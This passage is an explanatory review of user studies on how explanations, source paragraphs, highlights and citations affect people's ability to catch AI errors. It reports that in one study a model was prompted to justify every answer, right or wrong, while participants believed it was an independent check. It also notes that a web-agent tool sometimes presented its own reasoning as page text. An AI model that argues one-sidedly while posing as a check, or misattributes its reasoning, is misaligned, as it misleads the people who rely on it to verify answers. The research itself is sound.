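People who saw a wrong explanation rejected it only 35% of the time and did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they didn't notice a difference. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

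The paragraphs avoided this harm but did little to help people on the same claims, where accuracy was 54%, hardly better than guessing. Missing text is only part of the reason. The paragraphs contained every sentence needed for 81.5% of the claims, and ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those and 67.6% of the others. By these figures, the paragraphs could have settled about 32 of the 44 claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

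The groups were also small, and each person saw only four or five wrong explanations on average, so the 19-point gap between the paragraphs and the explanation has a standard error of about 9 points.

GPT-3.5 is long outdated, and its weaknesses helped people catch its mistakes. When people correctly overruled an explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7%). For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, which is in New York. A newer model would presumably be wrong less often, but its mistakes might be harder to spot.

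Irons and colleagues found the same problem with a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Their 162 participants checked answers that a model had extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. For each article, the answers gave the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

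One group could read the full article. Instead of the article, a second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a written explanation.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
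| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows, which do not appear in the paper, are calculated from accuracy and acceptance rate using the formula given earlier, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers each group judged were wrong. Irons and colleagues do report that people with explanations were significantly worse at judging wrong answers than either other group. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

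Out of every 100 answers, people with explanations would have let through about 18 errors, compared with 8 for people with the full article and 6 for people with the paragraphs. The explanation group was just as confident in its decisions as the other two groups. It also trusted the AI that extracted the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the article group and 4.3 for the paragraph group, although all three groups checked the same answers.

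The comparison between the paragraphs and the full article is closer. People with the paragraphs let through about two fewer errors per 100 answers but rejected about five more correct answers. So the paragraphs are better only if a missed error is more than about twice as harmful as a needless rejection, or if the 28% saving in time outweighs the extra rejections.

The paragraphs also don't seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They made people more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike, and both groups accepted right answers about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

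If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation would have led to the highest accuracy, 92%, compared with 89% for the article and 84% for the paragraphs. But people given the explanation would still have missed 60% of the errors.

Two details of the design probably widened the gap between the paragraphs and the explanation. The first is that the software chose paragraphs by searching the article for words from the answer and the question, so a planted error like the Canadian location for the Scottish study would bring up paragraphs that plainly didn't support it. By contrast, a search of the Lenn bridge passage for "3 May 1931" would return sentence 4.

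Irons and colleagues also told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Participants therefore had good reason to trust what they thought was an independent check. In fact, the researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway and they kept those objections. The 40% detection rate shows how people respond to one-sided advocacy presented as a check, and an honest check might well have exposed most of these errors.

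### Adding the other side or the source

People may follow wrong explanations because they see only one side, so Si and colleagues tested whether showing both sides would help. They asked ChatGPT to explain why each claim was true and, separately, why it was false. When ChatGPT's usual verdict was wrong, people who saw both explanations judged the claim correctly 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw only that verdict and its explanation.

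But accuracy fell from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT's usual verdict was right. Weighting the accuracy for right and wrong verdicts by how often each occurred gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with a single explanation.

One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The explanation supporting the claim repeated it, while the one against it correctly ranked him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and nothing on the screen showed which had reported it accurately. In the debates with verified quotations, judges could settle such a dispute, at least when one side quoted the relevant sentence.

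ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side. In 26.9% of the reasons people gave for their decisions, they said that both explanations reached the same conclusion. This was a useful clue, but it would appear less often with a model that is better at arguing for false claims.

The other remedy is to show the source along with the explanation, which is closest to what an assistant with citations does. In this group, ChatGPT's explanation cited the ten paragraphs displayed with it. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation saved no time. They rejected wrong verdicts 43% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw only the explanation. The paper's introduction describes this reduction in over-reliance as significant, but the results section reports a p-value of 0.15.

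Overall accuracy in this group works out to about 77%, the highest of the five groups but no better than the 78% people would have reached by accepting every verdict.

Warren and colleagues gave every participant access to the source and varied the explanation. The 208 participants saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, the screen showed a true-or-false prediction from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. The predictions were right for half of the claims. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same page with one click.

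One group saw an explanation of the verdict, based on quotations from the documents. A second group saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty that pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model called this false with 31% certainty. The explanation of the verdict pointed out that the claim came from a misquotation, and that the original text said a windmill on a good site could recover the energy in three years or less. The explanation of uncertainty was less helpful. It cited agreement between "expended to" in a document and "invested in building" in the claim as a reason for being less certain. Some participants who saw explanations of uncertainty said they found them confusing.

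This is how often people used the model's prediction instead of asking for more research:

| Explanation | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| All groups | 73.4% | 35.7% |

The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the predictions (p = 0.164), but it may still have had some effect. For wrong predictions, the difference between an explanation of the verdict and no explanation was 4 points, with a standard error of about 4 points if we treat all decisions as independent. The true difference could therefore be as large as 12 points. A difference of 33 points, which Irons and colleagues found between the explanation and the full article, is very unlikely.

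Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than one would expect from how rarely people follow links in ordinary use. The share was 83% without an explanation and 55% to 57% with one. The explanations replaced some of the reading without noticeably increasing the number of wrong predictions people used.

Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to the evidence. That may be right, but their experiment can't establish it because every group had the documents. Testing whether access to the evidence made the difference would require a group that had an explanation but no documents.

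Other features of the design could also have kept over-reliance low. People could ask for more research without penalty, and did so for 27% of the correct predictions. The certainty percentage was another warning, since people used high-certainty predictions 62.6% of the time and low-certainty ones 46.5% of the time. Everyone judged the same eight claims, so the result depends heavily on the four that the model got wrong.

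### Taking the explanation apart

A written explanation usually combines selected facts, an argument and a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separated these to see which help people and which mislead them.

People judged whether sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's assistant, were accurate. A second model, which the paper does not name and I will call "the checker", helped them.

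 The checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for text that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects exact quotations from the results, usually a couple of sentences long.
4. It explains, with references to the quotations, whether each claim is accurate.
5. It gives a judgement on each claim and on the whole sentence.

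Jain and colleagues ran the checker 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common judgement. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that judgement as the checker's confidence.

On all 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. People were more accurate only where the checker was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore tested their aids on these sentences.

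One group worked without the checker, and nine others each saw a different part of its output. The groups had about 72 people on average, and everyone could also search the web. The table shows how each aid changed accuracy compared with no aid, where "no clear change" means that the difference was not statistically significant:

| What people saw | Where the checker was right | Where the checker was wrong |
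|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Quotations and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Judgement | Better | No clear change |
| Judgement and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgement | Better (86%) | Worse (about 45%, calculated) |
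| Quotations, reasoning, judgement and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two full outputs with opposite judgements | No clear change | No clear change |

The groups that saw quotations could also see the search results. The 45% follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%, its accuracy of 86% where the checker was right, and the checker's own accuracy.

Quotations with search results were the only aid that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). With nine aids compared, one result at this significance level is not strong evidence. The quotations also did not do significantly better than the aids that included reasoning.

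Jain and colleagues call the quotations the only aid that helped when the checker was right without hurting when it was wrong. By their own significance tests, three other aids also meet that description. When the checker was wrong, accuracy was roughly 4 to 8 points lower with those aids (converted from the regression coefficients), but none of the differences was significant, though at least one came close. The quotations still have an advantage, because accuracy with them did not fall at all when the checker was wrong.

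The harm from the fullest explanations is much clearer. When people saw the reasoning and the judgement together, their accuracy on the cases the checker got wrong dropped from 61.5% to about 45%, even though they had the quotations, could search the web and had read several warnings that the output might be misleading.

In a further test, people still over-relied on the reasoning and judgement even when they could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy, although higher pay had helped in the maze experiments.

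None of the aids saved time compared with working unaided. People were slowest with search results alone, and the quotations also slowed them down considerably, perhaps because they followed the links and read more.

In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, unaided accuracy on the uncertain sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output with reasoning, judgement and confidence now lowered overall accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

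Practice also complicates the study's main result. When the checker handled its high-confidence sentences and people with quotations handled the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no aid. But the unaided ratings came from the first round and the aided ones from a later round. In the final round, when both groups worked at the same time, accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without.

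### Supplying information or recommending a verdict

Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from automation research between machines that gather information for people and machines that make or recommend a decision. A retrieved paragraph only supplies information, so people still have to think about the decision. A written explanation also recommends a verdict, and people who are given a recommendation tend to pay less attention, know less about the situation and miss more of the machine's errors.

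Their own experiment can't isolate the effect of the recommendation. The explanation group received a verdict but lost access to the source, so its members may have followed wrong explanations because they had no other information. The comparison between the paragraphs and the explanation in the study by Si and colleagues has the same limitation. But the group in that study that received both still followed most wrong verdicts, which suggests that lack of access doesn't fully explain why people follow them.

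Jain and colleagues provide the best test, because several of their groups saw the same kind of quotations. When the checker was wrong, people were right 64.0% of the time with quotations alone and about 45% of the time when the quotations came with reasoning and a judgement. A judgement without reasoning, or reasoning without an explicit judgement, reduced accuracy less. The checker's judgement therefore seems to mislead people most when it comes with reasoning.

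Even this test was imperfect, because the reasoning explained whether each claim was accurate, so people could often infer the verdict when the screen didn't display it. The test also had no group that saw quotations and a verdict without reasoning, so it couldn't show whether quotations keep people from being misled by a verdict alone.

The results of Warren and colleagues fit the idea better than they first appear to. All their participants saw the model's verdict, with or without an explanation. The explanation added arguments but no new recommendation, and over-reliance hardly changed. In the other three experiments, the explanation came with a verdict that the comparison group didn't see. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, that verdict was a second opinion supporting an answer already on the screen.

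However, this doesn't explain why reasoning made a judgement much more misleading in the DeepMind experiment but not in the one by Warren and colleagues. The explanations in Warren and colleagues' experiment pointed to specific passages in two documents on the same page, which may have made them easier to check. The claims, the models and the choices open to participants also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

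Source text doesn't necessarily expose errors when it is shown without a recommendation, either. Si and colleagues and Jain and colleagues found similar patterns. In the first study, source text raised accuracy by 18 points where the model was right but only 5 points where it was wrong. In the second, the gains were 8 and 2.5 points. Neither of the smaller gains is clearly different from zero. The claims that mislead a model may be hard for people too. In the DeepMind experiment, the quotations also came from a run that had reached the checker's verdict, so some of them may have favoured it.

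The best evidence that source text exposes wrong answers (claim 2) is therefore the 81% detection rate in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. But the errors participants had to catch were planted, and some had no basis in the article.

### Longer evidence and harder answers

In most of these experiments, people saw much more text than a single supporting sentence. Si and colleagues displayed nearly 1,900 words per claim, Irons and colleagues three paragraphs, and Warren and colleagues two documents. The quotations in the DeepMind experiment were closest in length to a single sentence, but people saw a list of them along with the search results. The checker had also looked for text on both sides, unlike a system that selects one sentence to support its own answer.

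Short evidence is likely to work worst for answers that combine several parts of a text. Irons and colleagues explored this by separating simple answers, such as the location of a study, from lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal. For simple answers, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with the explanation (p = 0.02) or the three paragraphs, although the difference from the three paragraphs could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

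When the answer was a list or summary, people with an explanation accepted it more often than people with the full article did, and people with paragraphs accepted it less often. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who couldn't find all the support in the paragraphs preferred to reject the answer. That is a sensible reaction to incomplete evidence, but it means people could reject a correct summary of a long report because no short extract covers all of it.

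## Highlights and links inside the answer: speed and missed errors

A reader given three paragraphs as evidence still has to find the relevant words. Some interfaces therefore link each part of an answer to the exact phrase, page or figure that supports it, using matching colours or a panel that opens when the user points at a claim. For the Lenn bridge, "12 March 1932" might appear in yellow in the answer and in sentence 7. Links like these tend to make checking faster, but they don't always help people catch more errors, and in one experiment people caught far fewer with them.

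### How a system makes the links

A system can make the links while it writes the answer, before it writes or afterwards. The timing affects which mistakes can slip through.

In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), the model makes the highlights as it writes. HoT is short for "highlighted chain of thought", and a chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The model learns from eight examples in the prompt to copy out the question, along with any accompanying passage, and put numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning and tags the matching words with the same numbers. The interface turns the tags into colours. Because the model chooses what to tag, it can leave out a fact that contradicts its answer. It can also copy the question wrongly, a problem with smaller models.

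The same approach works for figures calculated from data. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyses records of visits to an online shop. If it reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their shopping carts, pointing at the number opens a panel that shows how it was calculated. The software selected mobile visits from South Africa, found that users added an item to the cart in 67.3% of them and reached the checkout in 36%, and subtracted the second figure from the first. Because software calculates these figures, the model can't invent them. But the model still chooses the steps and writes the sentence, so it can leave out a filter or round a figure misleadingly.

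*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Hennigen et al., 2023) presents SymGen, a system in which the model writes a reference to a data field instead of the field's value, which software then fills in. This prevents copying errors, although the model can still refer to the wrong field.

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) reverse the order. Their system selects passages from the source, plans which ones each sentence will use, and then writes each sentence from its own passages. This keeps the links short and precise. But if the system selects sentence 4 of the bridge passage and not sentence 5, it will write "3 May 1931" and link the date accurately to the plaque.

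Matching an answer to its source after the answer is written works with any model's output. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) splits both the answer and the source papers into separate claims and uses a language model to pair those that mean the same thing. The software can make a false match when a sentence closely resembles a claim but differs in an important detail, such as the year. It may also miss support that exists.

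None of these methods checks the reasoning that leads from the linked facts to the answer.

### When highlights raise acceptance

Nguyen and colleagues tested the highlights with 63 students. They collected 120 answers that models had written with tags, 60 right and 60 wrong. Half of the answers were to arithmetic problems and half were to questions about a passage. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw answers from the same set with the tags removed.

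| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Acceptance rate (calculated) | 64.8% | 53.3% |
| Accuracy (calculated) | 69.7% | 75.5% |

The last two rows, which are not in the paper, assume that each group judged equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

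People with highlights took 24% less time, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. Acceptance of right answers rose by only 6 percentage points. The highlights therefore made people more willing to accept answers in general, and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The harm is also better established than the benefit. If the paper's reported spread is the variation between participants, and the groups were about the same size, the standard error of the difference is roughly 7 points on wrong answers and 6 points on right ones. On those assumptions, chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point drop in error detection but could easily explain the 6-point gain on right answers.

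Nguyen and colleagues recorded an answer as rejected when someone ran out of time, which may have exaggerated both differences. People without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their measured accuracy on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would be 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without, both below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. Out of 100 answers, people with highlights would needlessly reject about five fewer correct ones but miss 4.5 errors instead of 2.8. Leaving aside any time saved, highlights are then worth having only if a missed error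 is less than about three times as harmful as a needless rejection.

The tags also made the models more accurate, for example by an average of 2.6 percentage points on arithmetic. Users don't need to see the highlights to benefit from this, because a system could have the model write the tags and then hide them.

The wrong answers that people accepted suggest that highlights mislead when they leave out evidence against the answer. One question asked how many field goals the kicker Garrett Hartley made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentions one of 46 yards and one of 19 yards, and then, two sentences later, a game-ending one of 37 yards. The model didn't highlight the last one and answered "two". Someone who compares only the coloured words in the answer and the passage will find that they match. The missed field goal is in the uncoloured text, just as sentence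 5 would be if the system highlighted only the date on the plaque.

In other cases, the model highlighted the right facts and then made a mistake with them. It multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another problem, it forgot to subtract a youth club's contribution from the cost of a music festival. The colours show that the numbers came from the question, but the person checking still has to do the calculation, and may feel less need to after seeing everything else match.

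### Links to live pages

The work of a web agent, a model that operates a browser, is harder to check because the evidence includes the agent's actions. If someone asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, the answer depends on the location, filters and sort order the agent chose. An ordinary link may open the page without those settings.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built *HANSEL* to preserve them. After the agent finishes, a language model reads the log of its actions and selects the pages the answer relied on. HANSEL reopens these pages with the agent's settings in place and highlights the important parts in red. In one case, the agent had searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user could notice this in the search settings and correct the location on the same page.

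On 96 tasks, HANSEL found 86% of the pages that two researchers had marked as evidence, and 80% of the pages it selected were ones they had marked. About one in six of its highlighted snippets was invalid, in some cases because the model had presented its own reasoning as text from the page.

In the user study, 14 people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and a chat interface with links to the pages the agent had visited. Both interfaces included the agent's step-by-step log. Participants had to submit the correct answer within five minutes, so when the agent was wrong, they had to notice the mistake and correct it.

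Participants succeeded in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with the chat interface. Their successful trials took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the chat interface, or 22% less time with HANSEL. Looking only at successful trials could hide hasty mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues found almost the same effect across all 112 trials.

People finished without leaving the interface in half of the successful HANSEL trials (23 of 46), compared with 4.8% (2 of 42) for the chat interface. The chat interface contained no web pages to inspect, so the time saved is better evidence that HANSEL helped than this difference is.

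There is little evidence that HANSEL helped people catch errors. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. When the agent was right, the figures were 27 and 25 of 28. The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), and a study this small could also have missed a moderate increase in over-reliance.

Confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, without looking closely at whether they were correct. A researcher was present throughout, so people may check even less carefully at home.

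### Marking what does not match

An ordinary highlight shows people text that agrees with the answer, while marking an inconsistency shows them a reason to doubt it. For the answer "3 May 1931", an ordinary highlight would colour the date in sentence 4, and an inconsistency mark would flag the statement in sentence 5 that the plaque is wrong.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments that show how large the difference might be. In each, 90 people rated ten statements about the online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One third saw only the statements, one third also saw the computer code behind them, and one third saw a panel with the steps of the calculation, as it would appear if they pointed at the claim.

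All ten statements in the first experiment were correct. The average rating was 0.93 without an explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the linked panel. These ratings don't show that the panel helps people judge claims, because an aid that made them believe everything would also have raised them.

In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. In two, the researchers changed the wording, for example by turning "1,844 times higher" into "over 2,000 times higher". In the other two, they left out a filter, so a figure described as covering shoppers aged 45 to 70 actually covered all ages. The panel marked each inconsistency in red, and the wrong part of the statement was also red.

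| What people saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Linked panel, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without help, people rated the wrong statements higher than the correct ones. They did better with code, and with the panel they told the two kinds of statement apart almost perfectly.

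But the researchers had planted the errors, so the red marks were always right. Participants could have ignored the calculation and rated every red statement as wrong. No group saw the panel without the marks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the link from that of the red marks. Law and colleagues measured how accurate participants thought the statements were, but not how participants acted on them or how long they took.

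A real system would have to find the inconsistencies itself. Suppose 10 claims in 100 are wrong, and the system marks 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones. It would mark 17 claims, 8 of them wrong, and leave 2 errors unmarked. People who trusted the colours completely would catch 80% of errors, which may be better than they would do alone. But the other two errors might be harder to catch than they would be without the colours, especially in an interface like Law and colleagues' fact-checking tool, which uses blue for claims it classifies as correct.

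PaperTrail, by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, also shows what an answer leaves out. Beside each answer, it lists relevant claims from the source papers, with those the answer includes in teal and those it omits in red. If it worked as intended on the Lenn bridge passage, "The plaque is wrong" would appear in red beside an answer that gave the plaque's date. This depends on the software identifying the omitted claim as relevant to the question.

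Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA researchers, who edited two model-written drafts about papers on Mars exploration. The researchers also used a comparison interface, where clicking a highlighted sentence in an answer showed the original source text. Both interfaces had links, but only PaperTrail showed separate claims and omissions.

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 without it; p = 0.015), but they kept about as much of the model's draft. The similarity between the original and edited drafts averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, where 1 means no edits.

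Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people became more cautious but relied on the model as much as before. The conclusion about reliance is uncertain because their measure counts changed words, not corrected errors. Changing "1931" to "1932" would hardly affect the score, while rewriting a correct paragraph in a different style would lower it a lot. Participants may also have had little energy left for editing, since they found PaperTrail less usable and it took around 90 seconds to answer a new question.

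### Time saved and errors caught

PaperTrail is missing from the table below because the experiment did not count errors.

| Study | What the interface adds | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Matching highlights in question and answer | 24% less | Wrong answers rejected: 55%, against 72% without highlights |
| Zhang and colleagues | Live pages with highlights | 22% less in successful trials | Wrong answers corrected: 68%, against 61% with ordinary links; no clear difference |
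| Law and colleagues, second experiment | Steps of the calculation, with errors in red | Not measured | Wrong claims rated −2.17, against 1.63 with no explanation |

Earlier user studies also found that precise links save time. People checked facts faster with the system by Slobodkin and colleagues, and SymGen's references to data also sped up checking. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge and colleagues (2024) compared answers that ranged from direct quotation to free paraphrase. The freer answers seemed up to 200% more useful, but people took up to three times as long to check the cited information, and the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half. A quotation needs no link between the system's wording and the source's because the two are the same.

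People may check faster because they find the evidence sooner or because they stop looking sooner. The students in the HoT experiment probably did some of both. They were told to judge only from the reasoning on the screen, without scratch paper or outside sources, so they had little chance to look further. HANSEL's users could try a different search or open the page in a browser, and they used the browser in half of the successful trials. That may be why HANSEL saved a similar share of time without a visible loss in accuracy, though the tasks and types of error also differed.

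### Easy and hard decisions

How much highlights help may also depend on whether people could have answered without them. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and chose each subject's profession from five options, such as surgeon or physician. All saw a model's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for or against it.

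The researchers measured how hard each decision was by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

Difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the model got wrong, with difficulties from 0.10 to 0.66.

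Highlights reduced over-reliance on the model when decisions were easy, but the effect disappeared as decisions got harder. On the hardest ones, highlights may have increased over-reliance. This is likely because someone who already has a good idea of the answer can see that the highlighted words are poor grounds for a different one, while someone torn between two professions may take the same words as a reason to agree with the model.

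This seems to contradict the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones. But "hard" means different things in the two studies. A hard maze is slow to solve, though a path drawn through it is still quick to check. A biography can be short and still be hard because its text fits several professions, and highlighting some of the words doesn't rule any of them out.

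Finding an opening date in a 200-page report is hard in the way a maze is, so a link to the right sentence could help a great deal. Judging whether the whole report blames the mason or the county for the delay is more like the biography task. The highlights are only partly comparable to source links, however, because they marked words that had influenced a simple classifier rather than text someone had selected to support an answer.

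## Trust in citations, and whether people read them

In most experiments so far, the supporting evidence was on the screen or one click away. Ordinary assistants usually add a few links to their answers, and most people don't open them. A citation may still make an answer seem more trustworthy to people who never open the link.

### How often people open the sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people submitted the same wrong answer in 9 of them. The participants then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources.

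Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT's was wrong, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source. For example, one question was about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who at first accepted its answer noticed the mistake after checking the sources. But four times, people checked the sources and still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

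Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an imaginary model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with a written explanation, three links to real web pages, both or neither. People could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

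| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so people without any help accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Links alone helped people tell the two apart, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Still, people with links caught only 32% of the errors, and their overall accuracy was barely better than chance.

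Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, unless the explanation contradicted itself. For example, the answer to a question about Brazil was wrongly "yes", but the explanation included figures of 213 million people for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation had such a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't (p = 0.002). But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

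Warren and colleagues cite figures showing that when links were available, people opened at least one between 22.1% and 28.2% of the time, depending on whether the answer was right and had an explanation. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance.

In the think-aloud study, the rate was 63.8%, which suggests that people check more when a researcher is watching. Convenience may matter too, since 64% of participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment opened both documents for every claim when they were on the same page.

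When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time. Those who had links but ignored them were right 24.2% of the time, and people without links 19.5%. Since people chose whether to click, those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes against 1.1).

Of the people who opened a link, 63% still accepted the wrong answer. The linked pages tended to be accurate and relevant, but people had to find the important passage themselves. An evidence sentence would have saved them that step, though Kim and colleagues did not test one.

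### Clicks outside the laboratory

People seem to open sources even less often in ordinary web searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data that 900 US adults agreed to share. According to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*, people clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary in only 1% of the visits where a summary appeared. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits and in 15% of visits without a summary.

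The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* adds that the data covered nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025. The headline is misleading because the 1% is a share of visits. The share of people who clicked a cited source at least once that month may have been much higher.

The difference between 8% and 15% also doesn't measure how much the summaries reduced clicking, because Google displays them more often for some kinds of search than for others. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries in late 2024. They got an AI summary for 49% of searches phrased as questions, but only 4% of searches for a particular website. People looking for a particular site will usually click on it, which raises the click rate for searches without a summary.

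The 1% figure also doesn't measure how often people check answers that matter to them. Many searches are trivial, and some people can judge the summary from what they already know. But if people open sources no more often when a summary is wrong than when it is right, links would raise the error detection rate by at most one percentage point, even if opening them exposed every error.

### How much trust a citation adds

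Links can affect people who never open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to an answer without an explanation raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because an answer had no sources.

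Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations have to be relevant to increase trust. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when people hovered over them. Some people got addresses from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got addresses chosen at random from earlier participants' questions.

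Ding and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings. Leaving out the terms for age, education and other personal characteristics, it is

trust = constant + 0.394*C* − 0.268*R*

where *C* is 1 if the answer has a citation and *R* is 1 if the citation is random. A relevant citation therefore adds 0.394 points, and a random one adds 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126. This remainder is the estimated effect of a citation that has nothing to do with the answer.

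Ding and colleagues do not test whether the remainder differs from zero. The spread of the ratings and the size of the groups suggest a standard error of about 0.1 if the ratings are independent, but it is probably larger because each person gave ten ratings. The remainder could therefore easily be zero, or two or three times as large as estimated.

The abstract goes further, reporting that citations raised trust even when they were random. The closest test in the paper compares answers without citations (average rating 7.73) with answers whose random citations people had checked (7.55). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and the test leaves out the random citations that nobody checked, which were the large majority.

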